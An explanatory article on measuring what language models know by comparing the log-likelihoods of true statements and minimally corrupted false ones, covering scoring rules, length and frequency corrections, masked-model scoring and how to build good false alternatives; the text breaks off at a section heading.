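# Testing what language models know by comparing the likelihood of true and corrupted statements

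## What the test measures and the terms it needs

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and combining those predictions gives a probability for the whole sentence. Researchers can investigate which facts a model has stored by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to a true statement than to a nearly identical false one.

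A researcher gives a model a true statement, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and a false one, such as "Marie Curie was born in Vienna", and records the average log-likelihood of each, which measures how well the model predicts the sentence. If the true statement scores higher, that is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact. A single pair can come out right by luck, so the researcher repeats the comparison over hundreds or thousands of facts. Cohen's d then measures how far apart the true and false scores are, as the difference between their means in units of standard deviation. The choice of false statements matters a great deal, however many facts are tested, because false statements that tend to contain rarer words than the true ones will score lower whatever the model has learned.

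A corrupted statement is a true statement changed as little as possible so that it becomes false. The two statements form a minimal pair, and the pair gap is the true statement's score minus the corrupted statement's score.

### Scoring a text without generating one

Language models handle text in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At every position in a text, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the text. That product soon becomes very small, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood, which Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, write as

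$$\log P(x \mid c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

Here *x* is a text of *T* tokens, *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is all the tokens before it, and *c* is any context placed before the text. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and a score nearer to zero means a more probable text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Many papers flip the sign and call the result surprisal, or say that a model is "surprised". Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, explains that the word is meant only in its information-theoretic sense, that the text had a low probability.

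When a model generates text, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To score a sentence, the researcher instead supplies the whole sentence and looks up the probability the model gave each token. Each prediction is based on the supplied tokens before it, even if the model gave them tiny probabilities. This is called teacher forcing, a term from the training of neural networks.

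For the Curie pair, suppose every word is one token and the five words "Marie Curie was born in" have a combined log-likelihood of −12 nats. Suppose the model then gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2 and "Vienna" 0.004. The logarithms are about −1.6 and −5.5, so the totals are −13.6 and −17.5. Dividing by six tokens gives averages of −2.27 and −2.92 nats per token, and a pair gap of 0.65. The first five words add the same amount to both totals, so the whole gap comes from the last word. The comparison holds even though "Warsaw" has only a 20% chance and the most likely next token might well be the beginning of "1867", her year of birth.

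The procedure takes little compute. A typical language model can process all the positions of a supplied text in one forward pass, which is one run of the text through the network. KR-Test, a benchmark described in *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), therefore needs two forward passes per example, one for the true version and one for the corrupted version. *Beyond Perplexity* describes the compute required as comparable to that of ordinary validation during training.

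### Latent knowledge and base models

The test is meant to detect latent knowledge, which is factual information stored in a model, whether or not its answers express it. Hongler and colleagues make a related distinction between explicit and implicit knowledge. They call knowledge explicit if one can extract it quickly and reliably by sampling answers to well-chosen prompts, and implicit if an algorithm with access to the model's probabilities can extract it within a fixed amount of computation. Sampling is one such algorithm, so all explicit knowledge is also implicit, but they hold that some implicit knowledge is not explicit.

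Part of that surplus follows from the definitions alone. A model generally cannot report the log-likelihood it assigns to a sentence, but a researcher can read it directly, so the log-likelihood counts as implicit knowledge even though it is not a fact about the world. Only an experiment can settle whether the surplus also includes facts such as birthplaces and capitals.

Other researchers define latent knowledge through sampling. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model has latent knowledge of a term from a biomedical catalogue if at least one of 50 sampled answers gives the term's correct identifier. The two definitions can give different results. If the right answer has a probability of one in a thousand, 50 samples will miss it about 95% of the time, yet it may still be a hundred times as likely as a wrong one.

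Much of the work on likelihoods uses base models, which are trained only to predict text and have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A good reason to prefer them is that instruction training often makes log-likelihoods agree less well with human judgements of what is plausible, according to *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024). In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found something similar for truth. They compared the base and instruction-trained versions of 12 models using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement outscores a randomly drawn false one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The AUC of their proposed likelihood-based score fell from 0.736 in base models to 0.652 in instruction-trained models that received the statements in a chat format.

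### Why not simply ask the model

The obvious alternative to comparing likelihoods is to ask a model where Marie Curie was born and grade its answer. A base model may fail this test even if it knows the answer, because it continues text and may follow a question with more questions. Instruction-trained models do answer, but Hongler and colleagues point out that the result depends on the rule for picking tokens, that two runs can differ, and that a model may refuse a question its base version could have answered. *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* explains that a prompted model has to interpret the prompt and put its answer into the required form as well as solve the task, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure at any of these steps.

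Drawing many samples does not replace direct access to the probabilities, because a text with probability *P* appears only about once in every 1/*P* samples. With the invented numbers above, that means about 800,000 samples for the Warsaw sentence and 40 million for the Vienna one. If the model is given the first five words, the figures fall to 5 and 250, which is manageable, but they rise steeply again when the detail being tested is a phrase or a clause.

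There is also a case for testing generated answers, because they are what users see. A model can do well on likelihoods and still write poor answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did better than the others when the researchers scored supplied answers by likelihood, but could not compete with commercial models in free generation.

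Some researchers therefore run both kinds of test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text from 1700 to 1913 and checked whether it had learned anything later. They collected 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia timelines, covering 1700 to 2025, and measured the likelihood of a description of each event together with its year. For 1,744 of the events, they also asked the model to explain the event and give its date. Events after the cutoff were harder to predict for models trained on historical text, while difficulty varied comparatively little across the centuries for a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B. The likelihood test compared different events and used no corrupted statements, so vocabulary and subject changed along with the date, whereas a minimal pair holds them constant.

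### Which interfaces give the necessary access

The test needs the probability of each token in a text that the researcher supplies. Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute these probabilities. Commercial interfaces are less reliable, and their documentation needs checking, because an option for log-probabilities may cover only the tokens that the model generates. In FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, `logprobs` returns values for generated tokens and `prompt_logprobs` returns them for the supplied text. The `prompt_logprobs` option is an extension from vLLM, an open-source program for running models.

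OpenAI used to offer a way to get the likelihood of a supplied statement. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes an `echo` option, which returns the prompt along with the completion, and an accompanying `logprobs` option. The page names only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave all three a shutdown date of 28 September 2026, and by November OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, so they have presumably been shut down.

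OpenAI's newer models are a poor substitute. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 did return some. According to OpenAI's model documentation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, so they give no log-probabilities if the same rule applies to them. Several other GPT-6 models do have the setting, but log-probabilities for generated tokens alone would not be enough to score a supplied sentence.

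Some hosting companies still provide the likelihoods the test requires. Weights & Biases, which sells machine learning tools, lists `prompt_logprobs` and `echo` in its API reference. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on generated answers when testing the strongest closed models, and published likelihood tests heavily use models with downloadable weights.

### Where the ingredients come from

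The method combines two older lines of work, one on facts and one on grammar. For facts, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took facts written as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned them into sentences using handwritten templates such as "[S] was born in [O]". They defined a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing word, and measured this by ranking the correct word against a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

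Petroni and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound on what the model knew, since a different template might have retrieved a fact that theirs missed. Their test was also limited to single-token answers, and it ranked each answer against every other word that could fill the gap, including words that would also make the sentence true.

Linguists had meanwhile been comparing whole sentences. Katz traces the systematic use of minimal pairs on language models to work by Marvin and Linzen in 2018. The best-known collection is *BLiMP*, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, the best model they tried, scored 81.5%, compared with 88.6% for individual human judges. Warstadt and colleagues note that probability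 can stand in for grammaticality only if the pairs control for length and choice of words, a condition that applies equally to facts. The evaluation suite HELM later scored the same pairs by average log-probability per token (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022), the measure used in the Curie example.

Researchers then applied the comparison to facts as well as grammar. FACTOR (2023) compared true completions with similar false ones. BEAR (2024) kept LAMA's triples but dropped its fill-in-the-blank format. According to *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), BEAR writes out a full statement for the true answer and for each of several plausible wrong answers, scores each statement by its log-likelihood, and treats the statement with the highest score as the model's choice. This allows answers longer than one token. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) extended minimal pairs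 to everyday concepts such as helping and hindering, or left and right. Each of its 4,374 items has a text that fits one context and conflicts with another.

In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey and colleagues kept the claim fixed and changed the text before it. They scored each claim twice, once after an introduction announcing a factual statement and once after an introduction announcing a non-factual one. They compared this method with plain likelihood on separate true and false statements in eight languages. In English, plain likelihood reached an AUC of about 0.72 and the two-introduction score reached 0.78. In Hindi, they reached 0.55 and 0.58, close to chance. The comparison put plain likelihood at a disadvantage because it ranked statements on different subjects against one another, and a rare name lowers the likelihood of a true statement as much as that of a false one. Minimal pairs avoid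 this problem because both statements contain the same name.

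## Scoring a statement by its average log-likelihood

A statement's score can be its log-likelihood, which is a sum over tokens, or that sum divided by the number of tokens. With *S* for the sum, the average log-likelihood *A* of a statement *x* of *T* tokens is

$$A(x) = \frac{S(x)}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Some researchers turn the average back into a probability. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces factual knowledge from training data to a model's answers, uses $e^{A}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This changes the scale but not which of two texts scores higher.

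The sum and the average of the token log-likelihoods can rank two statements differently only when the statements have different numbers of tokens.

### Which tokens produce the gap

In the Curie example, the shared opening words added the same amount to both totals. In general, if the true statement *x*⁺ and the corrupted statement *x*⁻ share their first *k* tokens, those tokens cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other:

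$$S(x^+) - S(x^-) = \sum_{t=k+1}^{T^+} \log P(x^+_t \mid x^+_{<t}) \; - \sum_{t=k+1}^{T^-} \log P(x^-_t \mid x^-_{<t})$$

The scores of the tokens after the changed word do not cancel, even where the words are identical, because the model predicts them from a different beginning. For example, in "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and "Vienna is the capital of Poland", the scores for "Warsaw" and "Vienna" mostly reflect how often texts begin with those names. Any knowledge of the fact shows up in the score for "Poland".

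Opening words also tend to get low log-likelihoods. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) report in *Masked Language Model Scoring* that GPT-2 gave "San Francisco" a log-likelihood of −8.7 nats, of which "San" accounted for −7.7. If the true and corrupted statements open with different names, the difference between the names' log-likelihoods can therefore outweigh the difference that comes from the fact.

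One remedy is to put the words that differ first and score only the ending that the statements share. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions about causes and effects in *Surface Form Competition*. When the explanation for a bar's closing came last, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30AM" about −20. When the explanation came first, the words about the bar closing scored about −12 in both cases. With this order, summing and averaging the token log-likelihoods gave identical accuracy, because the scored text was the same for every option.

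Averaging also shrinks the gap between the true and false statements' scores, and it does so more for longer statements. If their total log-likelihoods differ by 3 nats and both statements have 12 tokens, the gap is 0.25 nats per token. If both have 40 tokens, the gap is only 0.075. In both cases, the model assigns the true statement about 20 times the probability of the false one. Averaging cannot reverse the sign of the gap when the two statements have equal length, but in a test set of mixed lengths, long statements will show smaller gaps for a reason unrelated to knowledge.

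### When the token counts differ

Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces, so similar-looking names may take different numbers of tokens. Suppose a true statement and its false counterpart share nine tokens, whose log-likelihoods total −18 nats. The true statement ends with one token at −4, and the false statement ends with three tokens at −5, −0.1 and −0.1. The total is −22 for the true statement and −23.2 for the false one, so the true statement scores higher. When the scores are averaged over tokens, the true statement gets −22/10 = −2.20 and the false one gets −23.2/12 = −1.93, so the false statement scores higher.

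The last two pieces of the false name are almost certain once the first has appeared, so together they lower the total log-likelihood by only 0.2 nats, but they raise the divisor from 10 to 12. As a result, the shared tokens no longer cancel. They contribute −1.80 to the true statement's average and −1.50 to the false statement's, which favours the false statement by 0.30. The endings favour the true statement by 0.03, so the reversal comes entirely from the shared tokens.

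Averaging log-probability over tokens can favor the form with more tokens. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested subject-verb agreement with verbs whose singular form takes two tokens and whose plural form takes one. After the early stages of training, the singular form always had the higher mean log-probability, even when the plural was correct. The paper concludes that dividing by the number of tokens "appears to be too strong".

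Sums have the opposite weakness. They may often select the shortest answer, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which documents the widely used testing program lm-eval, warns. Splitting a name into pieces does little harm by itself, as the 0.2 nats above show. The bias is more serious when the longer version contains more information, as "a village near Vienna" does compared with "Warsaw". Holtzman and colleagues mention another possible cause, which is that models may give too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so that each extra token lowers the sum a little more than it should.

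### Choosing a rule for length

The table applies several rules to the same invented pair, on the assumption that each shared token is a word, each ending is a single word, and the full statements are 47 and 50 bytes long.

| Scoring rule | True | False | Higher score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sum | −22.0 | −23.2 | True |
| Average per token | −2.20 | −1.93 | False |
| Average per word | −2.20 | −2.32 | True |
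| Average per byte | −0.468 | −0.464 | False |
| Sum over the changed word | −4.0 | −5.2 | True |
| Average over the changed word | −4.0 | −1.73 | False |
| Average after cutting both to 10 tokens | −2.20 | −2.30 | True |

Summing the token log-likelihoods is the best default when the two versions contain the same amount of information but a name splits into more tokens in one of them. It is also the usual choice for grammatical minimal pairs, according to *TokEval* (2026). *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also used sums for facts from BEAR, which had between 5 and 60 candidate answers each, and counted a fact as learned only if the true statement outscored every alternative. Using other scoring rules did not substantively change the paper's conclusions.

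Averaging the log-likelihood per token puts statements of different lengths on a common scale. If both statements in a pair have the same number of tokens, the average ranks them the same way as the sum. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) averaged over complete multiple-choice texts that differed only in the answer letter, so the two measures should agree. Their accuracy figures varied less than with generated answers, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 compared with 0.020.

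**Score per byte.** This is useful for comparing models with different tokenizers. As *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains, two models can assign the same likelihood to every text and still get different per-token averages. Dividing by the number of bytes *B*, the units in which a computer stores text, removes that dependence. Researchers usually report the result in bits:

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{S(x)}{B(x)\,\ln 2}$$

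A lower value means better prediction. Scores per byte are still not comparable across languages, since *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin one takes one. Per-token averages can make a model look better at a language it has never learned, because the tokenizer breaks text in unfamiliar scripts into many small pieces. Within a pair, a long false name still improves the score per byte, though usually less than it improves the score per token.

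**Scoring only the changed words** avoids dilution. Katz does this by ending the context just before the words being compared. This is the right choice when the changed detail comes last, since the gap between the true and corrupted statements' scores then equals the gap between their full sums. It works poorly for "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", because the score leaves out the likelihood of "Poland". Averaging over the changed words makes the token-count problem worse, as the table shows.

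The researcher can also truncate the longer text to the length of the shorter one, as KR-Test does. This works if the first piece of a split name is enough to identify it. If the false answer is "San Marino" and the cut leaves only "San", the false statement's score also includes the probability of San Francisco and San Diego. When the changed word comes early, truncation also removes closing words from one version and keeps them in the other.

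Researchers do not agree on a single rule. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses raw sums for BLiMP, a score per character for five other benchmarks and, for three more, a score corrected for the answer's general likelihood. The choice can affect which model appears best. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared two complete evaluation setups on six Norwegian models and found that the setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders. Besides length correction, the setups differed in question format, accuracy measure and how they combined tasks, so length correction may account for only part of the reversal.

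### Correcting for common words

Matching the token counts does not correct for word frequency. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but "Berlin" is a far more common word. If a model gives "Ulm" a log-probability of −5 and "Berlin" −4 after "Albert Einstein was born in", the false statement's total log-likelihood is 1 nat higher, perhaps only because "Berlin" is more common.

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, subtracts the log-probability that the words would have if a text were a random draw of words according to their frequency:

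$$\text{SLOR}(x) = \frac{\log P(x) - \log P_u(x)}{|x|}$$

Here *P*ᵤ(*x*) is the product of the individual word frequencies and |*x*| is the length. If the log-frequencies of "Ulm" and "Berlin" are −14 and −10, the corrected values are 9 and 6. The true statement now scores 3 nats higher, or 0.5 nats per word in a six-word sentence.

Linguists adopted SLOR to predict how acceptable people find a sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that in 2017 Lau and colleagues found SLOR the most successful of several scores. For later models, a score called PenLP worked better. It corrects only for length, and less strongly than an ordinary average does.

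To compute SLOR, researchers need word frequencies similar to those in the model's training data. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (*BLiMP-RO*, 2026) used the training text itself for the Romanian models they trained. For existing models, they estimated frequencies from Romanian Wikipedia and a sample of web text. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) likewise used English Wikipedia, because the training data of GPT-2 and OPT were not available.

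The result also depends on whether the formula counts tokens or words. If all tokens were equally frequent, token-based SLOR would equal the average log-likelihood plus a constant, and would again score the false statement higher in the nine-token example. Counting whole words avoids this. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that real token vocabularies come fairly close to equal frequency, which may be one reason averaging helps, because dividing by the number of tokens would then roughly correct for frequency.

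Such corrections do not replace comparison within pairs. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and tried to separate them by score. The average and SLOR separated them better than the other scores, but no AUC exceeded 0.75. The same models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of standard minimal pairs.

### Subtracting the answer's probability without its context

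Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much a context *c* raises the probability of an answer *y*:

$$\text{PMI}(c, y) = \log P(y \mid c) - \log P(y)$$

A model's estimate of the second term, *P*(*y*), can be erratic because models learn to predict text in context, and here the answer stands alone. Holtzman and colleagues therefore replaced *P*(*y*) with the answer's probability after a short neutral phrase from the same kind of text. In the example of the bar that closed, the phrase was "because".

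For the Curie pair, the neutral phrase could be "This person was born in". Suppose "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.01 after that phrase and "Vienna" 0.02. After "Marie Curie was born in", the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.004. Her name makes Warsaw 20 times as likely and Vienna only a fifth as likely, so the PMI scores are about 3.0 and −1.6. The correction removes the advantage Vienna had as a common birthplace.

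Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring rules on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. For the largest GPT-3 model, PMI with a neutral phrase was best or tied for best on 62.5% of them. The four sets below show how much the result depends on the task.

| Accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (%) | Sum | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
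| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

They suggest that PMI did badly on HellaSwag because the wrong endings are often odd even without the context, and PMI subtracts that evidence. On ARC Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, so their general likelihood helps identify them.

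Another drawback of using PMI to test facts is that it lowers the score of an answer that fits many questions, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. London is the birthplace of many people, so PMI will penalise it even when it is correct. It is therefore sensible to report both PMI and the uncorrected score.

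### Several wordings of one answer

An answer can often be worded in several ways, which split its probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. When they asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America, it gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability. The model's information about populations had not changed, but most of the probability for the correct country was now on wordings that were not among the options.

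Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would solve the problem, but a complete list is rarely available. Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when it is unnecessary. Let *M* be the total probability of the listed answers, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ the probabilities of the two most likely ones. Other wordings cannot change the winner if

$$1 - M < P_1 - P_2$$

If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to other wordings of the second answer, that answer would reach only 0.45.

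Minimal pairs seldom pass this check. In the Curie example, the two cities have a combined probability of 0.204. The remaining 0.796 is far more than the difference of 0.196 between them. Much of that remainder probably goes to dates and other continuations, but we can't tell from the inequality. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the answers in the prompt and adding two worked examples largely removed the problem for instruction-trained models. But this changes the task from predicting a statement to answering a question, and it lowered accuracy in some base models.

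The practical remedy is to use the most common wording for both answers, with the same capitals, spacing and level of detail. For example, "Warsaw" should be compared with "Vienna" rather than "Wien", which is less common in English.

### Scoring masked models such as BERT

Masked models learn to fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. BERT is the best-known example. They do not provide the left-to-right probabilities that make up a log-likelihood, so Salazar and colleagues used a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood:

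$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

The symbol *x*₍∖ₜ₎ means the whole text except token *t*. The researcher makes one copy of the statement per token, hides a different token in each copy, and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the hidden tokens. Scoring a 12-token statement this way requires running the model on 12 copies, while a left-to-right model can score it in one pass.

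The total is not the probability of the text, and it can be very different from a left-to-right model's score. RoBERTa, a masked model, gave "San Francisco" −1.0, compared with −8.7 from GPT-2, because "Francisco" makes a hidden "San" almost certain. The words before a changed detail also no longer cancel when the true and corrupted statements are compared, because the model uses that detail to predict them. The score should therefore always cover the whole statement.

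Words made of several tokens also distort the score. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that this inflates the scores of rare words. They instead hide the token being scored together with any later pieces of the same word. On BLiMP, this raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7% for the smaller RoBERTa model and from 84.2% to 84.7% for the smaller BERT model. The correction may matter more for facts, because tokenizers often split names.

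### The scoring procedure

For a left-to-right base model, the steps are:

1. Write the true and corrupted statements with the same punctuation, capitals and spacing, using the most common form of each name.
2. Tokenize each statement as a whole. Tokenizing the beginning and the ending separately can produce tokens that the model rarely met in training.
3. Put the model's beginning-of-text token first, so that the first word also gets a probability. Leave this and other special tokens out of the score and the token count.
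4. Run each statement through the model once. The output at each position is the prediction for the next token, so match it with the token that follows.
5. Convert the outputs to log-probabilities with the log-softmax function, and keep the value for each token that actually occurs.
6. Check that the tokens before the changed word have the same values in both statements, apart from rounding. A larger difference usually means that the outputs and tokens are out of step.
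7. Add the values to get the sum, and divide by the number of tokens to get the average.
8. Subtract the corrupted statement's average from the true statement's average to get the pair gap.
9. If the token counts differ, calculate the gap between the sums as well. Where the two gaps have opposite signs, replace the pair with one of equal token counts or use the sums for the whole test set.
10. If the answers differ greatly in frequency, add SLOR or PMI as a second score.
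11. Save the individual token values and report the scoring rule, so that other researchers can recalculate the results under a different one.

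## How the corrupted statements are made

Clumsy wording or a rarer word can lower a false statement's score regardless of what the model has stored, and no scoring rule can fully correct for this afterwards. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) notes that truth is mixed up with style, topic and frequency in ordinary text. The researcher therefore has to write pairs that do not differ in these other ways.

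In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), the true and corrupted statements have the same subject and template and differ in exactly one content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Some facts require changing more than one word.

### Kinds of corruption

| Change | True and false version | What it tests | Cue that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw / Vienna | Which place belongs to this person | One name is more common or has more tokens |
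| Number | Marie Curie won two / three Nobel Prizes | An exact quantity | Small and round numbers are more common |
| Date | Marie Curie was born in 1867 / 1876 | An exact year | Some years are more common, or clash with other dates in the text |
| Relation | Marie Curie was born / died in Warsaw | How the person and place are connected | The verbs differ in frequency and length |
| Direction | Irène Joliot-Curie was the daughter of Marie Curie / the same names exchanged | Who stands in which role | The sentences open with different names |
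| Cause | The earthquake caused the tsunami / the tsunami caused the earthquake | Which event produced the other | One order of the words is more familiar |
| Negation | Marie Curie was / was not born in Warsaw | Whether the model's score responds to "not" | The false version is longer and has a rarer form |

Entity swaps are the easiest to produce in bulk, because any list of people's birthplaces also provides wrong birthplaces to swap in. Numbers and dates need more care. A good replacement has the same form as the original, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters". A changed date can also make a sentence contradict itself. If a sentence says that a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2017, changing 2017 to 2009 lets a model reject it without any stored knowledge of the couple.

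Reversing the direction of a relation keeps the words identical, so differences in word frequency have little effect on the comparison. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) used pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Models separated possible events from impossible ones more clearly than likely events from unlikely ones. A laptop cannot buy anything, so this pair tests general knowledge about buying. A pair tests knowledge of a particular fact only if both versions are possible, as in the mother and daughter example.

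Vicidomini advises against using negation to make a statement false, though it looks like the simplest way. Negation adds a token and shifts every later word, so the true and corrupted statements no longer match position by position. It also changes whether the sentence affirms or denies something, which models represent separately from truth. Negated statements also cause problems for likelihood comparisons, so most test sets keep both versions affirmative.

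### Good and bad corruptions of one fact

The choice of false city can matter more than the choice between a city and a date. The table compares two imaginary models on "Marie Curie was born in". Model A has stored her birthplace and gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2. Model B has stored only that she was Polish and worked in Paris, and gives "Warsaw" 0.05. The gaps are in nats per token, assuming every version has six tokens.

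| False ending | Gap in model A | Gap in model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Krakow | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Paris | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Vienna | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Jakarta | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| quickly | 2.42 | 2.19 |

Krakow is the best of these replacements because it is also a Polish city. Model B should therefore assign similar likelihoods to the true and corrupted statements, and only a model with information about her birthplace should show a gap between them.

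Paris is the wrong birthplace for Curie but is strongly associated with her, because she spent most of her career there. Using it tests whether the model has connected the right city with her birth, and can push the gap below zero even in a model that has stored a good deal about her. Such corruptions are useful in moderation, but if a set contains only these, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the facts or that the associations are stronger than the facts.

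When the corrupted statement ends in "Jakarta", model B shows a gap of 1.42 even though it hasn't stored Curie's birthplace. A vague association between Curie and Europe would be enough to produce that gap. The ungrammatical ending "quickly" produces the largest gap, but a model that had learned English grammar and nothing about Curie would show it too. A test set full of such items would give every competent model a large mean gap and reveal little about which facts it has stored.

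Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured this effect with real models. They took a model trained on English, continued training it on Persian text with particular facts removed, and tested whether it could still identify those facts in Persian. Each of the 500 facts had two sets of four false answers. The random set used other answers to the same relation. The hard set used answers close to the true one, which for birthplaces included cities in the region that the person's name suggests. The transfer of facts from English looked substantially better with the random answers than with the hard ones.

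Under that rule, the hard alternatives for "Marie Curie" would be French cities, because the name sounds French, while those for "Maria Skłodowska", her name at birth, would be Polish cities. It makes sense to include both.

Using false answers of the same type as the true one removes the worst of the problem. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) varied the false answers in a different task, where models worked from material processed in advance. Questions were 18 to 47 percentage points easier when the false answers were of mixed types, while nearly identical false answers were not measurably harder than others of the same type. But the random answers of Oji and colleagues already had the right type and were still too easy, so for facts about people and places, the false answer should also match the true one in region.

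### Filling templates from a knowledge base

The triples and templates used in LAMA can also produce corrupted statements, if the researcher puts a wrong answer into the template. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, built their test this way from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia:

1. They started with 234 relations from an earlier test and removed two thirds by hand. They dropped relations whose answers change, such as a person's residence, and those with incomplete lists of answers, such as the materials an object contains.
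2. They removed subjects whose names reveal the answer. "Apple Watch", for example, gives away its manufacturer.
3. They used GPT-4 to flag answers of the wrong kind, such as the job title "president" in a list of named heads of government, and decided each case themselves.
4. They sampled facts so that each answer within a relation is correct equally often. In the older LAMA test, "Antarctica" was the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, so a model could do well by always choosing it.
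5. They favoured entities with Wikipedia pages in many languages. For the standard version, they also excluded entities whose pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023.
6. They wrote three templates per relation, with help from GPT-4, to reduce the influence of any single wording.
7. They put every answer from a relation's list into the template. For Uganda's capital, this gives one true statement about Kampala and false ones about cities such as Thimphu and Buenos Aires.

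The standard version has 7,731 facts in 60 relations. Of the 22 models that Wiland and colleagues tested, Llama-2-13B did best, giving the true statement the highest score for 66.9% of the facts. The smallest GPT-2 model did so for 13.5%, and random guessing would give 4.7%. Because the answers differ in length, Wiland and colleagues also compared scoring by sums with scoring by averages, and averages generally gave worse results.

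The wording of a template can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. For one relation about capitals, the accuracy of a BERT model fell by about 80% when the template said that a country "has its governmental seat in" a city, but Llama 2 models showed no such drop. A fact that appears missing under one template may therefore appear under another, so it is better to average over several. Oji and colleagues used five templates per relation and found that no model's accuracy varied by more than 5.2 points between templates.

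The main weakness of BEAR's method is that its false answers have the right type but are not especially close to the true one. A model that has stored only that Uganda is in Africa can rule out Thimphu and Buenos Aires as its capital. For capitals, Oji and colleagues instead used the country's largest non-capital city, the capitals of its neighbours and cities with similar spelling. They had Claude Opus 4.6 propose the false answers and then checked them.

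Researchers without a curated list can take false answers from their own test set. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) takes each false answer from another item, with the same relation and answer type where possible, and reports the difference in average log-probability between the true and false answers. Sindlinger and colleagues trained their own models and restricted BEAR to facts that those models had a fair chance to learn. Otherwise, a model might show no gap between true and false statements only because the fact was never in its training data.

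### Rewriting sentences with a language model

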